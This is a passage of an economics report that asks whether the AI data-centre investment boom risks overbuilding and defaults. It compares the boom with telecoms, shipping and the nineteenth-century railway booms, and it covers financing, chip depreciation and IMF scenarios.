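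As an industry grows, its next expansion becomes safer only if firms add the same amount of capacity each time. In the formula, the chance of overshooting depends on the ratio of new capacity to old, so an industry that triples its capacity has a 47 per cent chance of overshooting, however large it already is. It can also overshoot by more. If an industry goes from 10 units to 30 and customers want only 15, half of its capacity is idle. Amodei told Patel that the AI industry's computing capacity was roughly tripling each year. The telecoms figures are not a forecast for AI, but they illustrate why years of strong demand are weak evidence that customers will use the next tripling.

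Barbarino and Jovanovic concluded that telecoms companies had expanded too slowly. When one firm builds, every firm learns something about the size of the market, but that firm considers only its own profit. By this reasoning, the industry should have found the market's limit and crashed sooner.

The evidence for this is thin. The study measured capacity mainly by companies' sales, which don't show how much cable was unused. The industry also grew faster in the late 1990s than in the fitted model, so the model leaves part of the boom unexplained. The model assumes that firms knew the true odds, but many telecoms companies relied on false traffic forecasts.

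The model explains how a crash reaches suppliers. When telecoms companies stop expanding, their equipment suppliers lose orders, and the suppliers' shares fall the same day. If a supplier has few other customers, a misjudgement of demand two steps down the chain can hurt it as much as one of its own.

### Bubbles that appear only in hindsight

Share prices might even fall because a technology is succeeding. In Pástor and Veronesi (2009), *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, nobody knows at first how much a new technology will raise productivity. A few small companies try it, and the rest of the economy adopts it only if the results are good enough. At this stage, its failure would hardly affect most people. As wide adoption becomes more likely, everyone's income begins to depend on the technology, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by diversifying. They demand a higher return,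 so they pay less for the same profits.

For example, suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 million a year for ever and want a return of 5 per cent. The company is worth $200 million. Good news about its technology then raises its expected profit to $12 million a year, but investors now want a return of 8 per cent, so the company's value falls to $150 million.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of such an economy. The economy adopted the technology widely in about 2 per cent of them. In those histories, the value of the new companies relative to their capital typically rose steeply and then fell, over about five years on average. The other 98 per cent showed no such pattern. Investors in the model never expect prices to fall, and they earn a fair return for their risk across all the histories. But someone who looks back only at the technologies that transformed the economy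 will usually see what looks like a bubble.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that the fall in share prices depended on an artificial assumption that the economy must decide whether to adopt the technology on a single date, fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely decision from "never" to "now", and the risk to the economy jumps. If adoption can happen at any time, the risk builds gradually, and with the original settings share prices rise throughout. For this case, the original article had reported the ratio of share prices to capital, which falls only because capital grows faster than prices.

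Gutierrez and Ready also looked at the dot-com crash and found that profitability fell steeply along with share prices. If Pástor and Veronesi were right, prices should have fallen while the outlook for profits was still improving. The finding is strong evidence against rising risk as the cause of the crash, but it doesn't affect the warning about hindsight, which applies to any history written only about technologies that succeeded.

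### Overlooking what rivals have ordered

Dry-bulk shipping is a good test of the less flattering explanation. Its ships carry cargoes such as coal, iron ore and grain, and one ship is much like another. A new ship takes a year or more to arrive and then lasts for decades. When trade picks up, shipowners can charge far more, but only until the new ships are delivered.

*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) compares earnings, second-hand prices and orders for new ships in the shipping industry from 1976 to 2010 with the returns owners later received. An owner's return is what the ship earns plus any change in its resale price. When earnings were high, second-hand ships were expensive and firms ordered many new ones, but owners then tended to earn low returns. Buyers had paid as if the high earnings would last, but the new ships that firms had ordered pushed earnings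 back down.

Greenwood and Hanson attribute these misjudgments to two mistakes. Firms expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does (over-extrapolation), and they underestimate how much their rivals will respond to the same rise (competition neglect).

A hypothetical example shows how the mistakes combine. A fleet has 100 ships. Customers want 120 now but will want only 110 by the time new ships can be delivered. Owners keep ordering until they expect the new ships to fill the gap. Those who over-extrapolate think customers will still want 120, and those who neglect competition expect only half of the orders that will be placed.

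| Owners' mistakes | Gap they expect | Ships they order | Ships left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Over-extrapolation only | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Competition neglect only | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 40 | 30 |

Either mistake alone leaves 10 ships without work, but together they leave 30, because owners who expect a larger gap also overlook more rival orders. In a working-paper version of the study, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) estimated their model and found that it matched the shipping data only when it included both mistakes.

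Low returns after booms are hard to reconcile with the rational explanation, under which buyers should earn a fair return on average. Its defenders could reply that owners accept low returns in good times because shipping then seems safer. They could also reply that owners were unlucky in this period, which lasted thirty-five years but included only a handful of complete shipping cycles.

The result may not apply to every kind of shipping either. The master's thesis *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping* tested the same two ideas on container ships. It found over-extrapolation, but rejected competition neglect because the link between investment and later returns was not statistically significant. A weak link in one sample does not prove that firms took full account of their rivals. But a few large companies dominate container shipping, so they may find it easier to keep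 track of one another.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested for competition neglect in a laboratory experiment published in 1999. Players decided whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. More players entered when success depended on skill than when it depended on luck. This difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seemed to forget that the other volunteers were confident for the same reason.

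AI companies must know about their rivals' data centres, since many of them announce their spending plans to investors. Greenwood and Hanson's explanation can still apply if firms underestimate how much their rivals' capacity will reduce prices. Heavy spending alone doesn't show that firms are making this mistake, because in the contest model they predict their rivals' spending perfectly and together still spend most of what the prize is worth.

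### How often booms end in a crash

Accounts of overbuilding usually cite the railways and telecoms, but people may have chosen these examples because they crashed. A list of crashes cannot show how often booms end badly. To find that out, researchers have to choose booms without regard to how they ended.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) examined American share prices between 1926 and 2014. It found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had more than doubled within two years and beaten the overall market by more than 100 percentage points. It defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 per cent within a two-year period. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017), 21 of the 40 industries crashed in the next two years. The chance of a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period was 14 per cent.

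Crashes were more likely after steeper rises. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for those that had beaten it by 150 points. Nineteen of the 40 booms did not crash within two years. American health shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65 per cent a year for another three years.

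Even if the 40 cases were unrelated, a sample this small is consistent with a true crash rate anywhere between about 38 and 67 per cent. The range is wider still because some cases belong to the same wider boom. Some of the 19 industries that escaped a crash for two years may also have had one later. The study measures falls in share prices, not defaults, and nobody has a comparable figure for how often a construction boom ends in widespread default.

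Another way to avoid studying only crashes is to start with inventions. In their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared 88 technologies from a period of about 150 years, only some of which had produced bubbles. They concluded that bubbles were more likely when people were very uncertain about how a technology would make money and who would profit from it. When radio was new, for instance, it was unclear who would pay for broadcasts that anyone could receive for free.

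Uncertainty alone was not enough. Goldfarb and Kirsch also emphasised inexperienced investors, a compelling story about the technology, and companies whose fortunes depended almost entirely on it. An investor excited about radio could buy shares in the Radio Corporation of America, but nobody could buy shares in nylon alone because DuPont, which invented it, sold many other products.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* found that 37 of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 were accompanied by bubbles in the shares of the companies that brought them to market. That rate probably overstates the risk for a new technology, because an invention usually has to succeed before anyone calls it major. Pástor and Veronesi's warning about hindsight also applies here.

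### Competitive and concentrated industries

If neglect of rivals causes overbuilding, booms should end worse in industries with many competitors, where each firm has more rivals to track. Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips tested this in a 2010 Journal of Finance article. They compared how listed American companies in competitive industries and in industries dominated by a few firms fared after share prices, investment and new financing had been unusually high.

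In the 2008 working-paper version of *Real and Financial Industry Booms and Busts*, Hoberg and Phillips found that booms in competitive industries were followed by sharp falls in cash flow and share prices. A one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's valuation was associated with a 3 per cent fall in operating cash flow, and a one-standard-deviation rise in new financing with a 5.5 per cent fall. Among competitive growth industries, shareholders in the most highly valued fifth later earned over 3 percentage points a year less than those in the least highly valued fifth, after adjusting for the usual influences on returns. The gap was more than 10 points when each company, rather than each industry, counted equally. In concentrated industries the effects were less than half as large and followed no clear pattern.

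Hoberg and Phillips found much the same results when they left out the internet boom of 1998 to 2000. Another of their examples is the hard-disk industry, whose market value fell from $5.4 billion in mid-1983 to $1.4 billion as its net income dropped by 98 per cent. Investors had financed many similar disk makers, whose plans made sense individually but could not all succeed.

The AI build-out fits neither category neatly. A few hyperscalers dominate cloud computing, and these results suggest that firms in such concentrated markets are better at taking their rivals into account. Neoclouds and AI start-ups are more numerous, and many of them rent out similar chips or sell similar services. The results are also averages that hide a lot of variation.

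### Telling the two explanations apart

The returns from investing across many booms are better evidence of whether firms and investors misjudge demand than a high share price is. As *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out, anyone who calls a price too high is relying on a model of what it should be, and the model may be wrong. If firms and investors are learning sensibly about an uncertain market, the gains from booms that continue should make up for the losses from those that crash, whereas if they fail to account for their rivals, their returns should be poor on average.

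The evidence on returns is mixed. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found that industries whose shares had soared did not, on average, do unusually badly afterwards, which favours the rational explanation. Hoberg and Phillips, however, found that returns were predictably low, as did the shipping study. Greenwood and his colleagues also found that volatile prices, heavy trading and many new share issues, among other signs, helped predict which booms would crash. If investors could have seen those signs at the time, they were not using all the information they had. But such signs are harder to recognise during a new boom than to find afterwards in 40 past cases.

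Forecasts provide a cleaner test, because sensible forecasters should guess too low about as often as too high across many industries. Hoberg and Phillips found that analysts' profit forecasts were too high in competitive growth industries, especially the most highly valued ones, but found no such bias in concentrated industries. This pattern is hard to explain by bad luck alone, and is what we would expect if the analysts had overlooked the effects of competition. Changes in risk, of the kind that Pástor and Veronesi describe, explained some of the low returns that followed booms, but almost none of them in the most highly valued industries.

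The most direct evidence would come from companies' own plans. Suppose five AI companies each order enough computing to serve 30 per cent of the market. At most three of them can win that much, so their estimates of their own chances should average no more than 60 per cent. If each puts its chance at 90 per cent, they are too optimistic as a group, even if each has studied its own customers carefully. AI companies do not publish such estimates, but a lender that finances several of them could ask for the figures and add them up.

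## How late revenue turns into defaults

A company that invests its own money and misjudges demand earns a poor return. If it borrowed the money, it may also be unable to pay its lenders, who may then stop lending to other companies. How far the damage spreads depends on who borrowed, what they pledged as collateral, and how large a loss each party can take before passing it on.

### From cash flow to debt

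Large technology companies used to pay for most of their investment with cash from their businesses. Aldasoro and colleagues found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had historically carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies. But their capex has grown so quickly that it is testing how much of it they can fund with their own cash. Selling new shares can be expensive and leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Debt lets the companies spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which it earns money.

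The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2026 reproduces Morgan Stanley's July 2025 estimates of how the world would pay for $2.9 trillion of data centres through 2028. Hyperscalers' own cash would cover $1.4 trillion. Private credit would supply $800 billion, corporate bonds $200 billion, and securities backed by data centres or their rents $150 billion. The remaining $350 billion would come from private equity, venture capital and government funds. Hyperscalers have since raised their spending plans. They now issue 10 per cent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

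The type of obligation determines who loses first when a payment is late.

| Obligation | Who owes the money | What the creditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | The company that issued it | A share of whatever the whole company has, usually with no particular asset pledged |
| Chip-backed loan | Often a subsidiary that holds the chips and a customer's contract | The chips and the customer's payments, sometimes with a guarantee from the parent company |
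| Lease through a separate company | The separate company owes its lenders, and the tenant owes it rent | The building and the rent, for as long as the tenant is bound to pay |
| Take-or-pay contract | The customer, often an AI lab | The promised payments, usually with nothing pledged |

A Microsoft bond is safe even if one of the company's data centres stands empty, because Microsoft can repay it from other profits. Repayment of a chip-backed loan may depend on a single customer. Leases vary most in risk, since many let the tenant leave early. The BIS says that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly, and that a borrower might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. If two lenders each lent $3 billion against the same $4 billion of chips, both would believe they were fully protected, but the chips would not cover the $6 billion owed.

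Private credit funds can make any of these loans. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies have grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 per cent of all private credit, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The funds charge these borrowers 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, against 6.1 for borrowers in other sectors, and are about as likely to ask for collateral. Yet shareholders value AI companies as if their future were exceptional. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits. But their data cover companies in big data and cloud technology as well as AI, so rates on the riskiest data-centre loans may be higher than the average. CoreWeave, for example, has paid between 2.25 and 13 percentage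 points above the benchmark, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### Following one shortfall

In a hypothetical example, a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan. It has to repay $2 billion a year, ignoring interest. An AI lab has signed a take-or-pay contract for $4 billion a year, and running the chips costs $1.2 billion a year. That leaves the neocloud $2.8 billion a year for repayments, or 1.4 times what it needs. Two of CoreWeave's loans use the same ratio to set repayments.

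The first year goes to plan, but then the lab's sales come in late. At first, the lab can cover the shortfall by drawing on its cash, selling more shares, training fewer models or renting out computing it does not need. If this is not enough, it asks the neocloud to accept less. The neocloud agrees to take half, because if it insisted on full payment and the lab went bankrupt, American law would generally let the lab drop the contract and leave the neocloud to claim damages alongside the other creditors.

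Each year, the neocloud now receives $2 billion, has $0.8 billion left after running costs, and owes its lender $2 billion. Its loan may not adjust to the lower revenue. Cape Fear Advisors found that one of CoreWeave's loans requires the borrower to keep to the original repayment schedule if a customer's contract shrinks, unless the lenders agree otherwise. The neocloud's best protection is another customer. If the lab gives up half of the chips and someone else rents them at half the old price, the neocloud recovers $1 billion a year and is short only $0.2 billion. But if revenue is late across the industry, other labs will also be trying to give up computing capacity. A deposit from the lab would help too, and CoreWeave has been collecting advance payments from many of its customers.

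Suppose the neocloud finds no one and has $0.6 billion in cash. The cash lasts six months, and the company then misses a payment with $5 billion still to repay.

A lender that believes the lab's revenue is only a year late can still limit the damage from a default by postponing the repayments, and it will probably get all its money back. Private credit suits such renegotiation because one or a few funds hold the whole loan and deal directly with the borrower, whereas hundreds of bondholders would find it harder to agree. A guarantee from the neocloud's parent company or a chip maker would also protect the lender, though it would move the loss to the guarantor.

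If the lender decides not to wait any longer, it takes the chips. In an ordinary market they might sell for $6 billion. The lender would get back its $5 billion, and the neocloud would keep the other $1 billion. In a bust they might sell for $4 billion, so the lender would lose $1 billion and the neocloud's owners would lose their entire investment.

A second neocloud has the same chips and the same loan, but its customer pays in full. Even so, its lender can now see that the chips pledged for the $5 billion loan would sell for only $4 billion. As long as the customer keeps paying, the second neocloud can repay the loan on schedule, but it will struggle to refinance it or to borrow for anything new. Efraim Benmelech and Nittai Bergman found this effect among American airlines in a 2011 Journal of Finance article. When some airlines went bankrupt, others had to pay more to borrow against similar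 aircraft.

Lenders then become more cautious with everyone. If they had been lending 80 per cent of the price of new chips, a neocloud with $2 billion could buy $10 billion worth. If they now lend only 50 per cent, the same $2 billion buys $4 billion worth. Chip orders from neoclouds fall by 60 per cent, even though none of them has less money than before. Total chip orders fall by less if hyperscalers keep buying with their own cash.

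### How long chips keep their value

A loan is safest when the borrower repays it faster than the collateral loses value. Office buildings and aircraft can last for decades, but Nvidia releases faster AI chips about once a year, and there is no agreement on how long the older ones remain valuable.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, publicly accused large technology companies of making their annual profits look higher by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. Chips bought for $60 billion cost $10 billion a year if they last six years, but $20 billion a year if they last three. Burry estimated that the companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

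Nvidia told analysts that its customers spread the cost of its chips over four to six years because they use them for that long. It said that A100 chips, which it launched in 2020, were still heavily used. Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, told CNBC that when a contract for some H100 chips ended, a new customer took them at 95 per cent of the original price. But Amazon had cut its on-demand price for the same type of chip by 44 per cent that June. In 2025 Amazon also shortened the expected life of some of its servers in its accounts from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

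Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a chip to last, because a chip can still work but no longer be worth running. Suppose a data centre has a limited power supply. For each megawatt, its old chips earn $12 million a year, while new ones would earn $30 million and cost $15 million a year to buy. The owner would gain $3 million a year per megawatt by replacing chips that still work. If the owner can't get new chips, the old ones keep earning money.

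Intrator's customer renewed when computing was scarce, so the price shows what a chip is worth in a shortage. A lender needs to know what the chip will be worth when customers have stopped paying. No one can observe that yet, because the current kinds of AI chip have not been through a slump.

The IMF estimated how ten hyperscalers would be affected if their assets wore out sooner. Based on their accounts, their property and equipment last about seven years on average, though this includes buildings as well as chips. If everything lasted only three years, their combined operating profit margin would fall by more than 9 percentage points. If they then borrowed to replace what had worn out, their debt would rise from about $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The price of a credit default swap (CDS), which insures a lender against a borrower's default, would rise by about 0.6 percentage points,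 or $60,000 a year for every $10 million insured. These companies' swaps cost between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points at the time. The IMF described this as a risk to the hyperscalers' business and did not consider it an imminent danger to the financial system, but neoclouds have less profit to absorb such a loss.

### Fire sales

Even a chip with years of use left can sell for very little if the lender has to sell it at a bad time. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why in "Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity" (Journal of Finance, 1992). The buyers who would pay most for a specialised asset are usually other companies in the same industry, because they know how to use it. But if the whole industry is in financial trouble, they can't afford to buy, so the asset goes to an outsider who has less use for it, at a price below what it could earn for a company in the industry. Economists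 call this a fire sale.

Todd Pulvino tested the idea on used aircraft in 1998. Airlines short of money sold their aircraft for about 14 per cent less than the average market price, and in bad times they were more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry, such as banks.

The price a lender gets for its chips also depends on how many other lenders are selling. Suppose hyperscalers have room and power for another 20,000 chips and would pay $20,000 for each. Other buyers would first have to find a site, and would pay only $8,000. If only one lender is selling, and it has 10,000 chips, it gets $20,000 for each. If several lenders are selling 50,000 chips in total, they compete to sell to the hyperscalers until the price of every chip falls to $8,000.

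The table shows the neocloud's loan again, for chips that cost $10 billion. It compares chips that lose 20 per cent of their value each year with chips that lose 40 per cent, and assumes a fire sale cuts the price by another 30 per cent. All amounts are hypothetical and in billions of dollars.

| Years after purchase | Loan still owed | Chips age slowly | Chips age slowly, fire sale | Chips age quickly | Chips age quickly, fire sale |
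|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Slow ageing protects the lender almost completely, even in a fire sale. With fast ageing and a fire sale, the lender would lose $1.8 billion after one year but only $0.5 billion after three. The loan is therefore riskiest when it is new, as most loans are in a boom. If lending doubled every year, half of all money ever lent would have been lent in the past year.

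AI chips are in some ways better collateral than this suggests. One lab's chips can run another lab's models, and hyperscalers may have enough money to buy them when neoclouds cannot. A building with a grid connection may keep much of its value after the chips inside lose theirs. These advantages help most when a single borrower fails for its own reasons. When revenue is late for everyone, hyperscalers may also have spare capacity and little reason to buy more.

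In *The AI investment race*, fire sales are one reason that larger booms end in deeper busts. The more firms have borrowed, the more they lose when they have to sell their specialised hardware.

### Circular financing

A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI lab that then orders $10 billion of its chips. The chip maker records $10 billion in sales, though none of the money came from the lab's customers. The arrangement can still make sense, because the lab gets chips it can use, and both companies profit if its customers later pay enough for the services it builds with them. A supplier also knows its industry well, so it may judge a new customer better than a bank would.

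A chip maker that owns shares in a lab it supplies can lose twice if the lab fails, because the shares become worthless and the lab's future orders disappear at the same time. Stan reports that the IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". Makers of telecoms equipment ran a similar risk in the late 1990s when they lent to their customers.

In October 2026 Vamvakidis and Wu summarised the IMF's review of 14 such transactions since 2023. Investors supplied roughly $300 billion in equity, and another $650 billion came as debt. The recipients promised $1.4 trillion of future business in return. A handful of them accounted for most of the money and most of the promises.

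By a rough calculation, about a third of that revenue could fail to appear before the rest no longer covered the debt. If running costs take 30 per cent of revenue, $1.4 trillion in commitments leaves $980 billion. The $650 billion of debt, ignoring interest, is about two thirds of that. This is an illustration, not an IMF estimate, and the margin is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of commitments that could fail |
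|---|---|
| Running costs take 30 per cent, no interest | 34 per cent |
| As above, but with 8 per cent interest and repayment over five years | 18 per cent |
| Running costs take 50 per cent, no interest | 7 per cent |
| Running costs take 30 per cent, no interest, and investors also recover their $300 billion of equity | 3 per cent |

The last row tests whether investors get their money back, since nobody has to repay equity. A loss on that equity would hurt shareholders without causing a default.

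The true margin also differs from deal to deal. Two deals might each bring in $7 billion after running costs, with one carrying $2 billion of debt and the other $5 billion. Together they could lose half of their $14 billion and still cover their combined debt. But if the customer in the second deal stops paying after that deal has brought in $3 billion, its lender is $2 billion short, because the surplus from the first deal belongs to someone else. Timing matters in the same way, because revenue due in 2034 can't repay a loan due in 2029.

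The rough calculation also treats all $650 billion as debt that the promised revenue will repay. According to Stan, about $320 billion of it is owed by the firms that received the investment. These are the firms that promised to pay for chips and computing, so they have to fund those purchases as well as repay their own debt. If their sales are late, their lenders and suppliers will compete for the same cash.

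Circular deals can also make the sector look healthier than it is. The IMF found that the market value of several AI companies rose after they announced deals with labs such as OpenAI, and warned that such companies might report inflated revenues. It examined seven companies at the centre of the deals, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, and found that their shares gained about 12 per cent between September and December 2025, after accounting for moves in the wider market. The IMF attributed about 7 percentage points of that gain to the shares moving more closely together, which also makes them likely to fall together on bad news about one company.

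### When one failure causes another

*The AI investment race* also found that the failure of one AI company could spread to others through a chain of debts and investments, especially if a few firms held most of the connections.

When debts are concentrated among a few firms, a moderate loss can bring down a second firm. If a hypothetical lab fails owing $6 billion to one supplier with $5 billion of capital, the supplier fails too, and its own creditors begin to lose money. If the lab instead owes $1 billion to each of six such suppliers, all six survive.

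Spreading the debt does not always help. If the lab defaults on $36 billion owed equally to six suppliers, each would lose $6 billion and all of them would fail. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved a general version of this in the American Economic Review in 2015. In their model of banks that lend to one another, having many links makes the network safer when losses are small but more fragile when losses are very large.

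The companies at the centre of the AI network include some of the richest in the world. A hyperscaler that earns more than $100 billion a year can write off a $20 billion investment in a lab and still pay everyone it owes. Defaults are more likely to spread through a neocloud or a construction contractor. The BIS singled out engineering and construction firms, which have comparatively weak finances and would lose work as soon as hyperscalers cut back. Estimates of contagion also depend on knowing who owes what to whom, and many of these contracts are private.

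### The cost to the wider economy

Data centres have added less to the American economy than the sums spent on them suggest, because so much of the equipment is imported. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building them had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Aldasoro and colleagues had put the contribution of data centres and chip factories much higher, at an average of 0.4 percentage points of growth a year over three years, but acknowledged that this might be an overestimate because it counted imported equipment.

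If Furman is right, a halt in construction would not by itself cause an American recession. Much of the loss would fall on the countries that make the equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of the IMF's October meetings.

A fall in share prices could do more damage in the United States. The value of American households' shares, relative to their income, has more than doubled since 2010, according to the BIS. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that Americans spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. Suppose households own $50 trillion of shares and prices fall by 20 per cent. They would lose $10 trillion and, if the estimate also holds for losses, cut their spending by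 about $320 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of American GDP. Foreign investors would lose money too, since American companies make up about 64 per cent of a widely used index of world shares.

Companies that have nothing to do with AI could also find it harder to borrow. When a company's shares fall, its lenders have less protection against losses, so they tend to charge more interest. The BIS found that private credit funds, which lend to many small and medium-sized firms, had quadrupled their lending to AI and IT companies in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios. If those loans went bad, the funds would have less to lend to other businesses, such as a family-owned manufacturer. Vamvakidis and Wu add that the funds have promised some borrowers money on demand. In a crisis, many of those borrowers might ask for it at once.

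Most private credit funds lock up their investors' money for the life of the loans, about four to eight years, so they don't have to sell when investors panic. Funds sold to the public are less secure, and some had already returned money to anxious investors in 2026, although their contracts did not require it. Banks lend to many private credit funds. In the IMF's severe stress test, which covers a general crisis and not only an AI bust, banks holding 22 per cent of the world's banking assets would fall below their minimum capital, up from 18 per cent a year earlier.

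### Official scenarios

The IMF has published two estimates of how an AI bust would affect the world economy. In January 2026 it calculated that a market correction would reduce global growth by roughly 0.4 percentage points, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. In October it described a worse case, in which AI disappoints or earns far less than expected and investors lose confidence. In that scenario, American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge, the dollar weakens, and global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was. The two estimates assume different shocks, so they are not directly comparable.

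The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4 per cent in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. A loss of 1.3 points would leave growth of about 2.1 per cent, which would be a severe slowdown, with recessions in some countries.

Aldasoro and colleagues found a similar slowdown after earlier investment booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s. In the year after a boom ended, the country's growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower than during the boom. The largest drop followed the American technology boom of the 1990s, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. The average is only a rough guide because it covers so few booms, and other things were happening in these economies as well.

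Aldasoro and colleagues still judged the risks to stability moderate. AI-related investment was about 1 per cent of American GDP in mid-2025, half as large as the rise in IT investment during the 1990s, and AI accounted for only about 5 per cent of the average private credit fund's loans. In its April report, the IMF took a similar view of the hyperscalers' debt because these companies are so profitable. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, pointed out in October that the largest of them had entered the boom with plenty of cash.

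The comparison with earlier booms has become less reassuring since January. According to 凤凰网, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share than the country spent on its railways, electricity grid or internet. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that governments also have less room to respond than in earlier crises, because their debts are high and inflation has been rising again. A central bank trying to control inflation may be unable to cut interest rates as quickly as borrowers need.

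## The railway booms of the nineteenth century

Britain roughly tripled its railway network in the 1840s, in a boom that people at the time called the Railway Mania. The trains ran and passengers used them, but revenue fell short of expectations and investors lost much of their money. American railway booms ended in 1873 and 1893 with defaults on a huge scale, which Britain had largely avoided in the 1840s.

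### From Acts of Parliament to traffic

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could build, mainly because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). In 1850 it authorised eight miles. Building usually began about a year after the Act and then took several years. Companies never built about a third of the authorised lines.

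Britain spent 5.7 per cent of its GDP on railway construction in 1846, a peak of 6.7 per cent in 1847 and 4.7 per cent in 1848, according to figures in Campbell and Turner (2015), *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*. The peak was nearly twice the 3.6 per cent a year that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend on data centres. Odlyzko estimates that railway construction labourers outnumbered British Army soldiers by about two to one in 1847.

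Share prices crashed in October 1845, well before most of this spending, and by April 1850 they were 66 per cent below their peak. Dividends rose from 4.7 per cent of invested capital in 1843 to 7 per cent in 1847, while most of the new lines were still under construction, and then fell to 2.7 per cent by the end of 1850. The table shows why. It is calculated from the returns that Campbell and Turner collected and includes Ireland.

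| Year | Miles open | Total receipts | Receipts per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,343 | £6.2 million | £2,650 |
| 1846 | 2,765 | £7.6 million | £2,760 |
| 1847 | 3,603 | £8.5 million | £2,370 |
| 1848 | 4,478 | £9.9 million | £2,220 |
| 1849 | 5,447 | £11.2 million | £2,060 |
| 1850 | 6,308 | £12.4 million | £1,970 |

Receipts doubled in five years, but the network grew even faster, so each mile earned about a quarter less. Many new lines ran through thinly populated country, and others duplicated existing routes.

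### Partly paid shares and calls

Investors bought new railway shares with a small deposit, and the company later made "calls" for the rest as it needed money for construction. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this amplified the boom, because a small deposit gave an investor the gains on a whole share and many companies could raise money at once.

Suppose a share costs £20, with a deposit of £2. If the railway's prospects improve and a fully paid share would be worth £22, the investor's £2 stake is worth £4, so a 10 per cent rise has doubled the investor's money. But if a fully paid share would be worth only £12, the investor still owes £18 for it.

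An investor with £1,000 might pay £400 in deposits on 200 of these shares, leaving £3,600 to pay. A first call of £2 a share takes another £400, and the remaining £200 covers only half of the second. The investor must then borrow or sell something, probably while other shareholders are doing the same. Campbell found that calls pushed share prices down. Shareholders were also more likely to miss a call once a share was worth less than the payments still due on it.

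Calls resembled take-or-pay contracts in that investors had promised the money before anyone knew how much traffic there would be. But with calls, investors owed the money to the railway, so the people who had overextended themselves were often private savers. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. The shares originally cost £50 each, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by late 1849.

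Companies kept building long after the crash, and in 1850 they were still investing more than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much that a small return seemed better than none. This could be sensible. Suppose a company has spent £700,000 on a £1 million line that will earn £20,000 a year. The line will return only 2 per cent on its full cost, but finishing it will return 6.7 per cent on the remaining £300,000. A company can therefore be right to finish a line that it should never have started, and the added capacity will reduce other companies' revenue.

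Britain had a banking panic in October 1847, when calls on railway shares were at their heaviest. Its immediate causes were failed speculation in grain and an outflow of gold to pay for imported food. The calls made cash scarcer, but historians disagree about how much they contributed to the panic.

### Lines built to keep rivals out

Established railways did much of the building, and fear of competitors was one of their main reasons. In 1843, for example, the London and South Western Railway had the only railway between London and Southampton, a journey of 80 miles. By 1850 a passenger could take the Great Western to Basingstoke and use the London and South Western only for the last 32 miles, a journey of 88 miles in all. The Great Western had needed only a short extension to take much of its neighbour's traffic.

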